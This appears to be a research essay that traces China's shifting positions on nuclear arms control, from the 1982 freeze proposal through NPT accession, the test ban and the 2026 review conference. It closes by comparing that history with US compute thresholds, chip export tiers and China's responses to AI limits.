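1. All nuclear states agree not to use nuclear weapons. Until they do, each promises unconditionally not to use them against non-nuclear states or nuclear-free zones, and not to use them first against another nuclear state.
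2. The Soviet Union and the United States stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, and cut all types of their nuclear weapons and means of delivery by 50%.
3. After that, all other nuclear states also stop testing, improving and manufacturing them, and reduce their arsenals "according to an agreed scale and procedure".
4. Conventional disarmament goes ahead at the same time, starting with a promise by all states not to use conventional arms for intervention, aggression or occupation.

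Huang also called for strict international verification, sanctions against violators, and an equal right for every state to take part in the negotiations and in supervising the results.

This was an early Chinese design for a fair freeze. At the same meeting, Ireland's prime minister, Charles Haughey, recommended a two-year standstill in which neither superpower would add warheads or delivery vehicles. Huang's plan went further, requiring the superpowers to stop and then cut their arsenals by half before China had to limit its own. Huang argued that whoever gains the upper hand in an arms race tries to "freeze the status quo", while whoever is behind tries to catch up. He was criticizing both Moscow, which wanted a freeze first, and Washington, which wanted reductions first. The complaint about freezes was also an American one that year, as President Reagan had objected that a freeze would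 lock in a Soviet lead.

Huang's proposal would have left both superpowers far ahead of China. A 50% cut from the stockpiles of about 1980 would have left the United States with some 12,000 warheads and the Soviet Union with 15,000, while China had perhaps 200 by outside estimates. Even so, a superpower had reasons to hesitate. Huang gave no date for completing the cuts, and China could have gone on testing and building while they took place. Washington and Moscow would have made large, verified reductions in return for a promise whose details the smaller powers still had to negotiate. Huang offered to stop development and production and to make reductions, but he named no percentage for China. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a Carnegie Endowment volume, goes further than his offer when it describes China as willing "to do the same" once the superpowers had halved their arsenals.

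The plan was still more negotiable than China's 1963 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons without inspection. The CIA's *China at the UN*, written before the session, predicted that Beijing would use its independent stand to set itself apart from the superpowers and win favour in the Third World. This was probably right, since neither superpower was likely to accept the terms. But a proposal made for effect can also show what its author considers fair, and Chinese officials have demanded ever since that the largest arsenals be cut first. Some later designs for AI limits follow the same order and would bind the leader first.

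### From the IAEA to accession

China took its first practical step toward the treaty during trade talks with the United States. According to *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros, 2001), China agreed to join the IAEA in 1983 while negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement, and a few months later it endorsed the principle of non-proliferation for the first time. It entered the agency in early 1984. Sha Zukang, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, later recalled that his colleagues had seen the agency as a "watchdog" for the developed countries, but that its technical help for China's young nuclear industry improved their opinion of it (Wilson Center, *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, 2016).

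Membership of the agency brought new Chinese promises about exports, though it did not open China's weapons plants to inspectors. According to Yuan (2002), in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, testimony for an American congressional commission, China declared that it would sell nuclear goods only for peaceful use, under the agency's safeguards, and to buyers who agreed not to pass them on without Chinese consent.

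The treaty itself remained a delicate subject for longer. Medeiros lists two Chinese articles on it, from 1988 and 1990, that may be the first published openly. By early 1990 Chinese officials had decided to attend the treaty's review conference for the first time, which he takes as a sign that they had virtually decided to join.

On August 10, 1991, Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China would sign the treaty "in principle". France had announced the same intention earlier that year, so all five acknowledged nuclear powers would soon be members, as the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty* noted. The standing committee of China's legislature formally decided to join on December 29.

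Sources differ on the date China joined because three governments keep the treaty's documents. A British minister gave March 9, 1992 in a parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, 1992), and Chinese writers use this date. An American status list, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, gives March 17, when China deposited its papers in Washington. France announced its decision to join before China did but acceded only on August 3, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1993).

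### What China said on joining

The American list reprints a translation of the statement that China attached to its accession. In it the government supported the treaty's aims but insisted that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was "not an end in itself", only a step towards abolishing them. The countries with the largest arsenals should take the lead by halting testing, production and deployment and by "drastically reducing" their weapons. The government then asked for five further measures:

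- a promise by every nuclear power not to use the weapons first, and a treaty to that effect
- a similar promise and treaty against using or threatening to use them on unarmed countries and nuclear-free zones
- support for such zones
- the withdrawal of all nuclear weapons stationed abroad
- an end to the arms race in space

It also declared Taiwan's signature and ratification of the treaty void.

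This list repeats several of China's complaints from 1968, above all the lack of a promise not to attack states without nuclear weapons. The statement omits the earlier charges of monopoly and discrimination, as well as the objection to having two classes of member, which would have been awkward for China to raise when it was about to join the privileged class.

China's offer had also become vaguer since 1982. Huang had promised that if the superpowers stopped and cut their arsenals by half, China would stop and cut as well. By 1992 China had dropped the 50% figure and said only that "tangible progress" by the largest powers would "create conditions" for a disarmament conference of all the nuclear-weapon states. But by joining the treaty, China took on a new duty to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

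Sha remembered the document as "a statement of reservations". In treaty law a reservation exempts a country from part of the text, and China claimed no exemption. A foreign ministry spokesman had stressed in August 1991 that China would sign without conditions. The statement is better understood as a list of demands on other countries, and China's membership did not depend on their meeting them. Sha also misdated the accession to 1993 and China's entry into the IAEA to 1980. His recollection of the mood is more useful. He said that Chinese officials still considered the treaty somewhat tilted towards the nuclear powers and regretted that it did not mention no first use. But they could see that disarmament was making progress and felt that a big country should show willingness.

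### Seven explanations and the dates they imply

Scholars and participants have given several reasons for China's decision, and each implies a different time when a critic of a limit would start to defend it.

| Explanation | A critic comes round when | Date this implies for China |
|---|---|---|
| China had already built its arsenal | the rule lets it keep what it has | 1968, or 1971, when it took its UN seat |
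| The superpowers began to cut | those ahead accept limits themselves | from 1987 |
| Developing countries accepted the treaty | the countries it claims to speak for have joined | gradually, in the 1980s |
| China was isolated after 1989 | it needs foreign goodwill | 1989–1991 |
| France decided to join | it is about to be the last one outside | mid-1991 |
| The United States offered trade and threatened sanctions | joining pays, or staying out costs | 1983–85, and again from 1991 |
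| China acquired arms-control specialists | enough officials understand the rule and have a stake in it | from the late 1980s |

The treaty had let China keep its arsenal since 1968, so if that had been enough reason to join, China would have done so twenty years earlier. The main thing China would give up by joining was the freedom to export nuclear technology as it chose. After China promised in the mid-1980s to require safeguards on all its nuclear exports, joining added less to its obligations, at least on paper. The order of events makes the first explanation more plausible, but this is an inference, and it does not explain why China then waited until 1992.

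Medeiros gives most weight to the superpowers' arms cuts and the attitude of developing countries. Chinese officials had long held that the growth of the largest arsenals was a more basic problem than new states acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, and on July 31, 1991, ten days before Li's announcement, they signed a treaty to reduce their long-range weapons. A senior Chinese military specialist told Medeiros that the easing of the arms race was especially important to the armed forces' support for joining, and Sha gave much the same reason. Both men had an interest in presenting the change as a matter of principle.

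The 1982 terms were still far from being met, since neither superpower had halved its arsenal and the United States was still testing. But Huang had set those terms for limits on China's own weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed no such limits. China could therefore join the treaty and still apply the 1982 terms to any agreement that would restrict its arsenal.

Chinese officials had objected to the treaty partly on behalf of developing countries, but by 1991 most of those countries had signed it. Zambia, Tanzania and South Africa all joined between May and July of that year. Although India, Brazil and Argentina were still outside, Chinese diplomats could no longer claim to speak for the Third World by rejecting the treaty. Medeiros considers this trend and the superpowers' cuts together to have been necessary for China's accession, and possibly sufficient.

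Medeiros gives much less weight to China's isolation after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. Kaifu was the first head of government from a major industrial democracy to visit Beijing since then, and Japan had made non-proliferation central to its relations with China, so Li clearly chose both the timing and the guest deliberately. But the internal debate had begun before 1989, and Medeiros thinks isolation explains little beyond the timing of the decision. If China had joined mainly because it needed friends, its support for the treaty would probably also have faded as its foreign relations recovered, and it did not.

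Yuan lists France's announcement that it would join the treaty among the events that pushed China to announce its own accession, along with the discovery of Iraq's secret bomb programme and the exposure of China's sale of a reactor to Algeria. France's decision could leave China as the only acknowledged nuclear power outside the treaty, just as the Algerian sale was drawing attention to Chinese exports. These pressures explain why Li spoke in the summer of 1991, but not why China had taken part in the review conference a year earlier.

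It is harder to tell how much American influence mattered. Medeiros's doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), argues that American incentives and pressure played a "significant and enduring role" in changing Chinese policy between 1980 and 2001. This need not contradict his article of the year before, because the thesis covers two decades of policy on nuclear and missile exports, of which the treaty was only one part. The nuclear trade talks do seem to have brought China into the IAEA, but there is less evidence that American influence led it to join the treaty. Reginald Bartholomew, an American under-secretary of state, lobbied for accession in Beijing in June 1991, a month after Washington had imposed sanctions over missile technology. But joining the treaty was not enough to get China the nuclear trade it wanted. The 1985 cooperation agreement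 took effect only in 1998, after China had made further concessions on exports.

Arms control specialists are the least visible cause of China's accession. From the early 1980s Stanford University invited researchers from China's foreign ministry and military institutes to learn about arms control, and Princeton University and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, later ran similar programmes. In 1988 a Chinese nuclear weapons institute co-hosted the country's first international conference on the subject. Medeiros estimates that China had three to four times as many experts in 2000 as in 1980. These experts could tell their superiors what the treaty required, which the commentator of 1968 had often got wrong. But governments also train specialists because they have already decided to negotiate, so the growth of the profession was partly a result of the new policy.

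No single explanation covers both the long delay and the final date. The most convincing account is that the treaty required no cuts to China's arsenal, the superpowers had begun to disarm, and the Third World had mostly stopped objecting. France and Tiananmen help explain why the announcement came in August 1991. *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* (Zhu, 2019), by a Chinese law professor, says that changes at home and abroad led China to realise in the 1980s that the treaty was "essentially beneficial to world peace". This fairly describes a change in China's position, but it leaves out how much the treaty had favoured China all along.

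### Nuclear exports before and after 1992

China began disavowing proliferation well before it changed its practice. In the early 1980s, according to Medeiros, Chinese organisations sold nuclear equipment and material without safeguards to would-be nuclear states in Latin America, Africa and South Asia, and gave direct and extensive help to Pakistan's weapons programme. From the mid-1980s Chinese officials repeatedly said that China did not advocate, encourage or engage in proliferation, and the accession statement used almost the same words. The Wisconsin Project's *China*, a collection of such statements, includes a foreign ministry spokesman's assurance in January 1989 that nuclear cooperation with Pakistan was entirely peaceful.

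Questionable sales continued after China joined. In February 1996 the *Washington Times* reported that China had supplied ring magnets, which are used in uranium-enrichment centrifuges, to a Pakistani plant outside IAEA safeguards. A foreign ministry spokesman said in March that China had never sold Pakistan any nuclear technology or equipment, and in April he called the report a mistake by the CIA. On May 11, 1996, the ministry promised that China would not help facilities without safeguards. Yuan puts the sale at 5,000 magnets and notes that analysts often cite it as a failure of government oversight. He also considers less innocent reasons why China's actions differed from its statements, including profit, narrow readings of its treaty duties, and deliberate laxity to gain leverage over American arms sales to Taiwan.

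China adopted its tightest controls in 1997 and 1998. It issued regulations on nuclear exports, joined the Zangger Committee (a group of supplier countries that agrees which goods require safeguards), and assured Washington in writing that it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. The United States then allowed the 1985 trade agreement to take effect. Medeiros found that by the early 2000s China's nuclear exports were few, under safeguards and limited to goods with both civilian and military uses, although Chinese firms still helped missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. American pressure therefore better explains why China enforced its promises than why it joined the treaty, and the fact that a country has signed a treaty is poor evidence that its companies have begun to obey it.

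### The decision to make the treaty permanent

At the 1995 conference, China had to decide whether to support making the treaty permanent. The United States, Russia, Britain and France wanted a permanent treaty, while some developing countries, including Egypt and Mexico, wanted to extend it by at most 25 years. China publicly called only for a "smooth" extension, which Medeiros describes as deliberately ambiguous wording.

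Sha, who in effect led the Chinese delegation, had worked with the Americans for almost three years to make the treaty permanent. He said in a 2016 interview that when he reached New York, he discovered that his government had decided to support an extension of only 25 years. His opponents in Beijing argued that a permanent treaty would let the five nuclear powers, which by then included China itself, keep their weapons forever. They also argued that rich countries had not delivered the help they had promised with civilian nuclear energy.

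Sha says he got the decision reversed with three arguments. The first was that many of the countries sponsoring permanent extension were small developing states friendly to China, and opposing them would be politically wrong. The second was that a 25-year limit would signal to other governments that they could start preparing for a legal bomb in 2020. The third was that the sponsors already made up a majority of the members, which was all the treaty required, so Chinese opposition would achieve nothing. Sha is the only witness to this episode and credits himself with the outcome, but his story is consistent with China's ambiguous public position. If it is accurate, the objections of 1968 still had enough support in Beijing to come close to deciding Chinese policy in 1995, and they failed mostly because of the views of other developing countries.

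The old charge also still appears in official documents. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the treaty a cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation and promises to uphold its authority. It also says that China built its own bomb to "break the nuclear monopoly", and it still expects the countries with the largest arsenals to cut first.

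## Equal limits on unequal arsenals: testing, fissile material and three-way talks

China continued to complain about arms control after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Six years later, in April 1998, *A Statement by H.E. Mr. Sha Zukang* (Sha, 1998) accused some countries of using arms control treaties to "restrain and weaken other countries' military capabilities" while seeking absolute security for themselves. As a nuclear-weapon state, China could no longer complain of unequal rights, but it could still object that the same rule affects a large arsenal and a small one very differently.

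The table compares the five nuclear-weapon states. The figures for China's fissile material and warheads come from *Nuclear Disarmament China*, a profile by NTI, an American non-profit, and the other figures are rounded outside estimates. The uranium totals include some reactor fuel, and the warhead totals exclude retired weapons.

| Country | Nuclear tests | Highly enriched uranium (tonnes) | Plutonium for weapons (tonnes) | Warheads, 2025 |
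|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 480 | 38 | 3,700 |
| Russia (tests by the Soviet Union) | 715 | 680 | 88 | 4,300 |
| France | 210 | 30 | 6 | 290 |
| Britain | 45 | 22 | 3.2 | 225 |
| China | 45 | 14 | 2.9 | 600 |

### The 1996 test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on September 24, 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty had allowed. It does not divide its members into classes. In 1963, before it had carried out any nuclear tests, China had demanded a ban on all of them.

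By 1996 a nuclear test ban would freeze the United States and China at very unequal levels of test experience. The United States had conducted about 23 times as many tests as China, and its weapons designers could use the results to check computer models of their warheads. Under a ban, Chinese designers would have data from only 45 explosions.

China chose to finish testing before it signed the test ban. The Soviet Union had stopped in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, but China carried out nine tests after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, six of them while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the ban. Outside analysts think it wanted smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles. France also carried out a final series of tests before signing. China tested its last device on July 29, 1996, began a moratorium the next day, and signed the treaty as soon as it opened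 for signature. It seems to have wanted enough tests for the weapons it had planned, and it did not hold out for anything close to equality with the United States.

Thirty years later China has still not ratified the treaty, which cannot come into force until 44 named countries have done so. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and many observers suspect that Beijing is waiting for Washington. In 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported "significant progress" in the country's domestic preparations. China has also been the second-largest contributor to the treaty's budget since 2020 and has taken on the construction of 11 monitoring stations. The ministry added that China had conducted the fewest tests of the five powers, although by the usual count it has conducted as many as Britain.

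American officials doubt that China has kept to its moratorium. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that China had conducted a prohibited test in 2020. The Chinese ministry says China has done nothing contrary to the test ban. Very small explosions are hard to detect, and the United States, Britain and France called at the conference for better ways to monitor them.

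### A ban on making bomb material

Countries make nuclear bombs from two fissile materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament, a forum of 65 countries in Geneva, agreed to negotiate a treaty against producing more of them for weapons. The mandate calls for a "non-discriminatory" treaty, meaning one that applies to every country alike. The conference works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked the talks since 2009, arguing that a halt to production would lock in India's larger stock.

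China could make the same argument against the United States and Russia. At about 4 kilograms of plutonium per warhead, a common assumption, China has enough for some 725 warheads, the United States for 9,500 and Russia for 22,000. NTI expects China's arsenal to grow from 600 warheads to 1,000 by 2030. An immediate halt to production would therefore stop the Chinese build-up well short of 1,000 unless designers used less plutonium in each weapon. It would barely affect the United States and Russia, which already have far more plutonium than their warheads need. These figures are rough, and the uncertainty in the estimate of China's plutonium alone puts its limit between 575 and 875 warheads.

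Chinese enthusiasm for the ban has cooled since China began to need more fissile material. In 1998 Sha listed the ban among five proposals and wanted governments to conclude negotiations as soon as possible. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on the Elements of the Final Document* (2026) still supports negotiations, but only in the Conference on Disarmament and only as part of a "comprehensive and balanced" programme, which in practice means also taking up disarmament, security guarantees and weapons in space. China can safely support the treaty on these terms because the conference is unlikely to agree to start negotiations.

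A moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons could begin without a treaty. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have each declared that they no longer produce it. Outside analysts believe China stopped around 1990, but its government has never announced a halt. Chinese diplomats have argued that nobody could verify a moratorium and that it would distract from a treaty. At the 2022 review conference, they insisted on removing a call for a moratorium from the draft. The objection about verification is reasonable, but it applies equally to the moratorium on nuclear tests, which China supports.

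In March 2026 the Chinese government took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 plant in Chongqing, an underground complex for making plutonium that China abandoned in the 1980s, when it was 85% built. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the plant as a demonstration of restraint, but the diplomats could learn nothing about current production from visiting it.

### Three-way talks

American governments have also wanted China to join arms control talks with Russia. When President Trump raised the idea in August 2025, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China and the United States were "not at the same level at all" in nuclear capabilities, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. New START, which had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026, making the matter more urgent. Chatham House's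 *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out that this left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

Later that month Mao Ning, Guo's colleague, said that China's forces were "not in the same league" as those of the United States and Russia (Yeni Şafak, *China rejects US demand to join trilateral nuclear disarmament talks*, 2026). China gave its fullest refusal on April 29, when Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, called the American proposal for multilateral talks an attempt to shift responsibility from the country with the largest arsenal onto others, and said that "China has no interest in them" (*Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, 2026). He also urged Washington to accept Russia's offer to keep observing the expired limits, which means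 China supports a freeze for the United States and Russia while refusing one for itself.

The arithmetic behind this position is sound. The United States has about six times as many warheads as China, and Russia has about seven times as many. A freeze would preserve those ratios, and so would an equal percentage cut by all three countries.

The superpowers have gone well beyond the cuts that China once asked for. In 1982 Huang Hua demanded that each halve its arsenal before China accepted limits. Since about 1980 the American stockpile has fallen from some 24,000 warheads to 3,700 and the Russian from 30,000 to 4,300, a cut of about 85% each. The American stockpile was once more than a hundred times the size of China's and is now about six times. In 1998 Sha complained that the next treaty would leave each superpower with 3,000 to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads, and New START later allowed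 half as many. But Huang also required the superpowers to stop improving their weapons, and neither has, so Chinese officials can still say that his terms are unmet.

Chinese officials no longer say how far the largest arsenals must shrink before China joins disarmament talks. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that all nuclear-weapon states should join "when conditions are ripe", but gives no number or date. It is fair to demand that the largest arsenals shrink first, but without a figure, China alone decides when they have shrunk enough.

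China also refuses talks as if attending them meant accepting cuts. Yeaw pointed out that Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges all five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate. China could negotiate and still argue for a lower or later limit on the larger arsenals, or for different totals for different countries, like those the naval treaties of the 1920s set for battleships.

China's position softened in the autumn, at least on nuclear risk. On October 20 The Irish Times' *Of nuclear arms and men* (2026) still reported that Beijing did not want disarmament talks. On November 19 Xi Jinping, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *Россия, КНР и США договорились вести диалог по снижению ядерных рисков* (2026). Trump also told the other two that the three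 countries could work together to reduce their stockpiles, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says U.S., Russia and China Can Discuss Nuclear Arms Cuts* (2026). *Trump stresses responsibility of U.S., China, Russia for world peace, stability* (2026), the account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, omits that remark. Talks on risk might produce hotlines or warnings of missile launches, which would not limit the size of any arsenal, so China can take part without giving up its argument about who must cut first.

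### China's case at the 2026 conference

China's papers for the review conference keep some of the vocabulary of 1968 but use it differently. They now refer to "nuclear monopoly" as history, to explain why China built its bomb. "Discrimination" no longer refers to the treaty's two classes of member. In *Statement by Amb. SHEN Jian of the People's Republic of China*, Shen (2026) asked for a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" order and complained that a few powerful countries apply the existing rules selectively.

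Shen's main examples of these double standards were the US and British agreement to supply Australia with submarine reactors and weapons-grade uranium, and military strikes on nuclear facilities under international inspection. Chinese officials named Iran's facilities elsewhere, and Sun added that Israel should give up its nuclear weapons and join the treaty. The complaint has some force, because the United States and Israel bombed Iran even though it had accepted inspections, while Israel has never accepted the treaty's limits. But the Chinese statements left out that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The foreign ministry also objected to using non-proliferation as a "decoupling" tool to justify export controls, and Chinese officials make the same charge about advanced chips.

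The conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The United States insisted on a paragraph saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text to the members.

Earlier changes to the text are more awkward for China. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes what was lost. The removed text included things China had asked for, such as a reference to no first use and a successor to New START, and things that would have been unwelcome in Beijing, including criticism of growing arsenals and a moratorium on producing fissile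 material. It is not public which country asked for which deletion.

The five also avoided a duty to report on their arsenals. Earlier drafts would have made them present reports for discussion in every review cycle. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) recounts that the last draft required this only in the next cycle, in a "private plenary". When the Americans tried to save the section on the review process as a separate decision, the Chinese delegate replied that members could not pick one part out of a package. This is a normal position in talks that require consensus, but it helped the five avoid even the weaker duty.

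### India's charge and China's answer

India now makes much the same case against the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the *People's Daily* made in 1968. It never joined, and it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state because its first nuclear explosion was in 1974, seven years after the cut-off in Article IX. India also refused to sign the test ban in 1996. Its diplomats argued that countries with long testing records could go on improving their weapons in laboratories without committing to a date for disarmament. After India's tests of May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, described the division between permitted and forbidden nuclear powers as "nuclear apartheid".

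China's answer is that India should accept that status. In its 2026 working paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on countries outside the treaty to join it promptly as unarmed states and open all their nuclear sites to international inspection. India would have to dismantle its arsenal while China kept and enlarged its own. In 2016 China also opposed India's application to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, because India had not joined the treaty. Yet China has sold power reactors to Pakistan, which has not joined the treaty either, and says an older agreement covers the sales.

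Chinese officials have a better argument in principle when they say that the privilege is supposed to be temporary. They want all five powers to promise publicly not to keep nuclear weapons permanently, and China is the only one of the five that promises never to use them first. But China took no part in negotiating the treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, which 122 countries adopted in 2017. In 2023 it voted against a UN resolution supporting the treaty, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks compliance with the treaty. Chinese diplomats said they understood the wishes of unarmed states but called the treaty's approach "divorced from the international security reality". Much the same criticism could be made of China's own 1963 proposal to abolish nuclear weapons.

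The build-up weakens China's case further. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security" and does not engage in arms races. Outside estimates put the arsenal at 500 warheads at the start of 2024 and 600 a year later, which is more than Britain and France have together. Some of this growth has a serious military reason. The United States is developing a missile defence system called Golden Dome, which might stop a small force that could retaliate today. But if China's minimum rises with other countries' plans, outsiders have no upper limit to check, especially as China insists that disclosure must be voluntary.

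China can still fairly ask countries with six or seven times as many warheads to reduce first. Its objection to nuclear privilege is much less convincing, because China has that privilege itself and wants to deny it to India.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works list many differences between the two technologies, but Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even if the technologies aren't closely similar, partly because past failures serve as warnings.

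One such failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals are unlikely to see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

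China's later record suggests that a lagging country's willingness to accept an equal limit may depend less on the size of the gap than on whether it still needs what the limit forbids. China accepted the test ban with 45 tests to America's 1,030, because it had finished the tests it needed. It resists a halt to plutonium production, where the gap is smaller, apparently because it may need more plutonium. Two cases cannot prove the pattern, but it is reasonable to ask whether it would also hold for a limit on training AI models, since a country still building up its AI industry has much to lose from one.

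It would also lose more than military strength. Countries without nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, but the civilian and military sides of AI are harder to separate. The same model that helps a company write software may also help an attacker break into a network. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, a cap on such models could hold back a country's whole economy. In this respect the ladder-kicking charge is stronger against limits on AI than it was against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and closer to what List had in mind when he wrote about industry.

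AI limits also lack an obvious dividing line. Article IX sorts countries by the date of their first nuclear explosion, but AI capabilities grow gradually, with no comparable test event. Whoever sets the limit at a number of training operations or a benchmark score will be suspected of choosing it to suit themselves. Several works in Hatz's review add that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger. This makes the safety reason for a limit easier to dispute.

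An American president can offer to scrap warheads because the government owns them, but private companies develop most frontier AI models. To offer a pause in AI development, a president would first have to bind companies that compete with each other as well as with China, and the Chinese government would have to bind Chinese companies.

The speed of AI development makes the inequality less stable. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years and an old warhead can still destroy a city, so a lead in either keeps its value for decades, while a leading AI model may be ordinary within a year. The nearest equivalent to a stock of plutonium is a country's supply of advanced chips, and several of the works in Hatz's review therefore propose controlling it. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and anyone with a copy of a finished model can use it without the chips that trained it.

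## US compute thresholds, chip tiers and licences, and China's answers

The American government has tried to control AI training runs, chips, rented computing power and finished models. Some of its rules impose safety duties on American companies, while others restrict what foreigners may buy or use. Chinese officials and experts tend to treat them all as one policy of containment, so it matters what each rule measured and to whom it applied.

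### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that a company had to describe how it protected the model from theft and hand over the results of its safety tests. Companies also had to report large data centres and any large computing job that a foreign customer ran on their machines. GPT-4 had needed about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the requirement would first apply to a later generation of models.

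The order did not forbid any training run or put any duty on Chinese laboratories that used their own computers. Its burden fell mainly on the leading American companies, so they were the ones it would have slowed, if any. According to Belfield, a draft Chinese AI law, like the order, tied its duties to the amount of computing used in training. The report on foreign customers was the part most likely to bother Beijing, because it could show Washington how much computing power Chinese companies rented from American ones.

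Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* notes that President Trump withdrew Biden's AI order soon after taking office in January 2025. American companies no longer had to send the federal government these reports, but the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022, remained. A Chinese critic could fairly point out that Washington had lifted the burden on its own companies while keeping the one on China's.

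### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework divided the world into three groups, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could get advanced chips without limit. Sales to about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, needed a licence that officials would normally refuse. Every other country got a quota.

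The quota was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines how many operations a chip can perform each second with the length of the numbers it works on. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government could double its quota by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count against the quota, so the rule would have constrained a country that hoped to train frontier models but hardly affected a university or hospital. Poland, a NATO member, was in this middle group, as were Brazil and India.

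The rule also introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same threshold at which American companies had been required to report training runs. Models whose developers had published the weights were exempt.

China's commerce ministry responded the same day, January 13. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025), it objected to the tighter controls on chips and "model parameters", the extension of American jurisdiction abroad, and obstacles to third countries' normal trade with China. The ministry also called the rule a blatant violation of multilateral trade rules. That charge is hard to judge because governments dispute the scope of the national security exception in those rules.

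The foreign ministry went further on January 14. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the United States had split the world into tiers to maintain its supremacy, and that its real purpose was to "deprive developing countries, including China, of the right to make their own progress" (Wang and Zhang, 2025, *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules*, Global Times). Few official statements come so close to the full ladder-kicking charge. Guo alleged that the rules were unequal in effect and were meant to be, and he dismissed the security justification as overstretched.

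The experts the newspaper quoted were calmer. Lü Xiang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thought the restrictions might slow China in some areas but would not stop it from catching up, and that companies such as Nvidia would lose a huge market. Hu Ming, an executive at a Chinese data company, called the rule a "futile attempt" that could slow China's AI for a time and would strengthen its resolve to make its own chips. These views are hard to reconcile with Guo's, since a futile rule cannot deprive a country of its right to develop, unless the harm is real but temporary, which is roughly what Hu said.

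The tiers never came into operation. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", a complaint close to Guo's. China gained little from the withdrawal, because older controls still applied to it. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if it operates in Singapore or the United Arab Emirates.

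### Three tiers and two classes

Guo's complaint about tiers resembles the older Chinese complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state. The systems differ in several ways, however.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the rules | The superpowers drafted them, others negotiated changes, and each member chose to join | The United States alone |
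| What decides a country's class | A nuclear explosion before January 1, 1967 | Washington's view of its alliances, export controls and security risks |
| Whom the class follows | The state | The country, and also its companies wherever they operate |
| Limits on the top class | No cap on weapons, but a duty to negotiate disarmament | No cap on chips, but some limits on where companies may put them |
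| Limits on the bottom class | No nuclear weapons from any source | Almost no advanced chips made with American technology, but no ban on making chips or training models |
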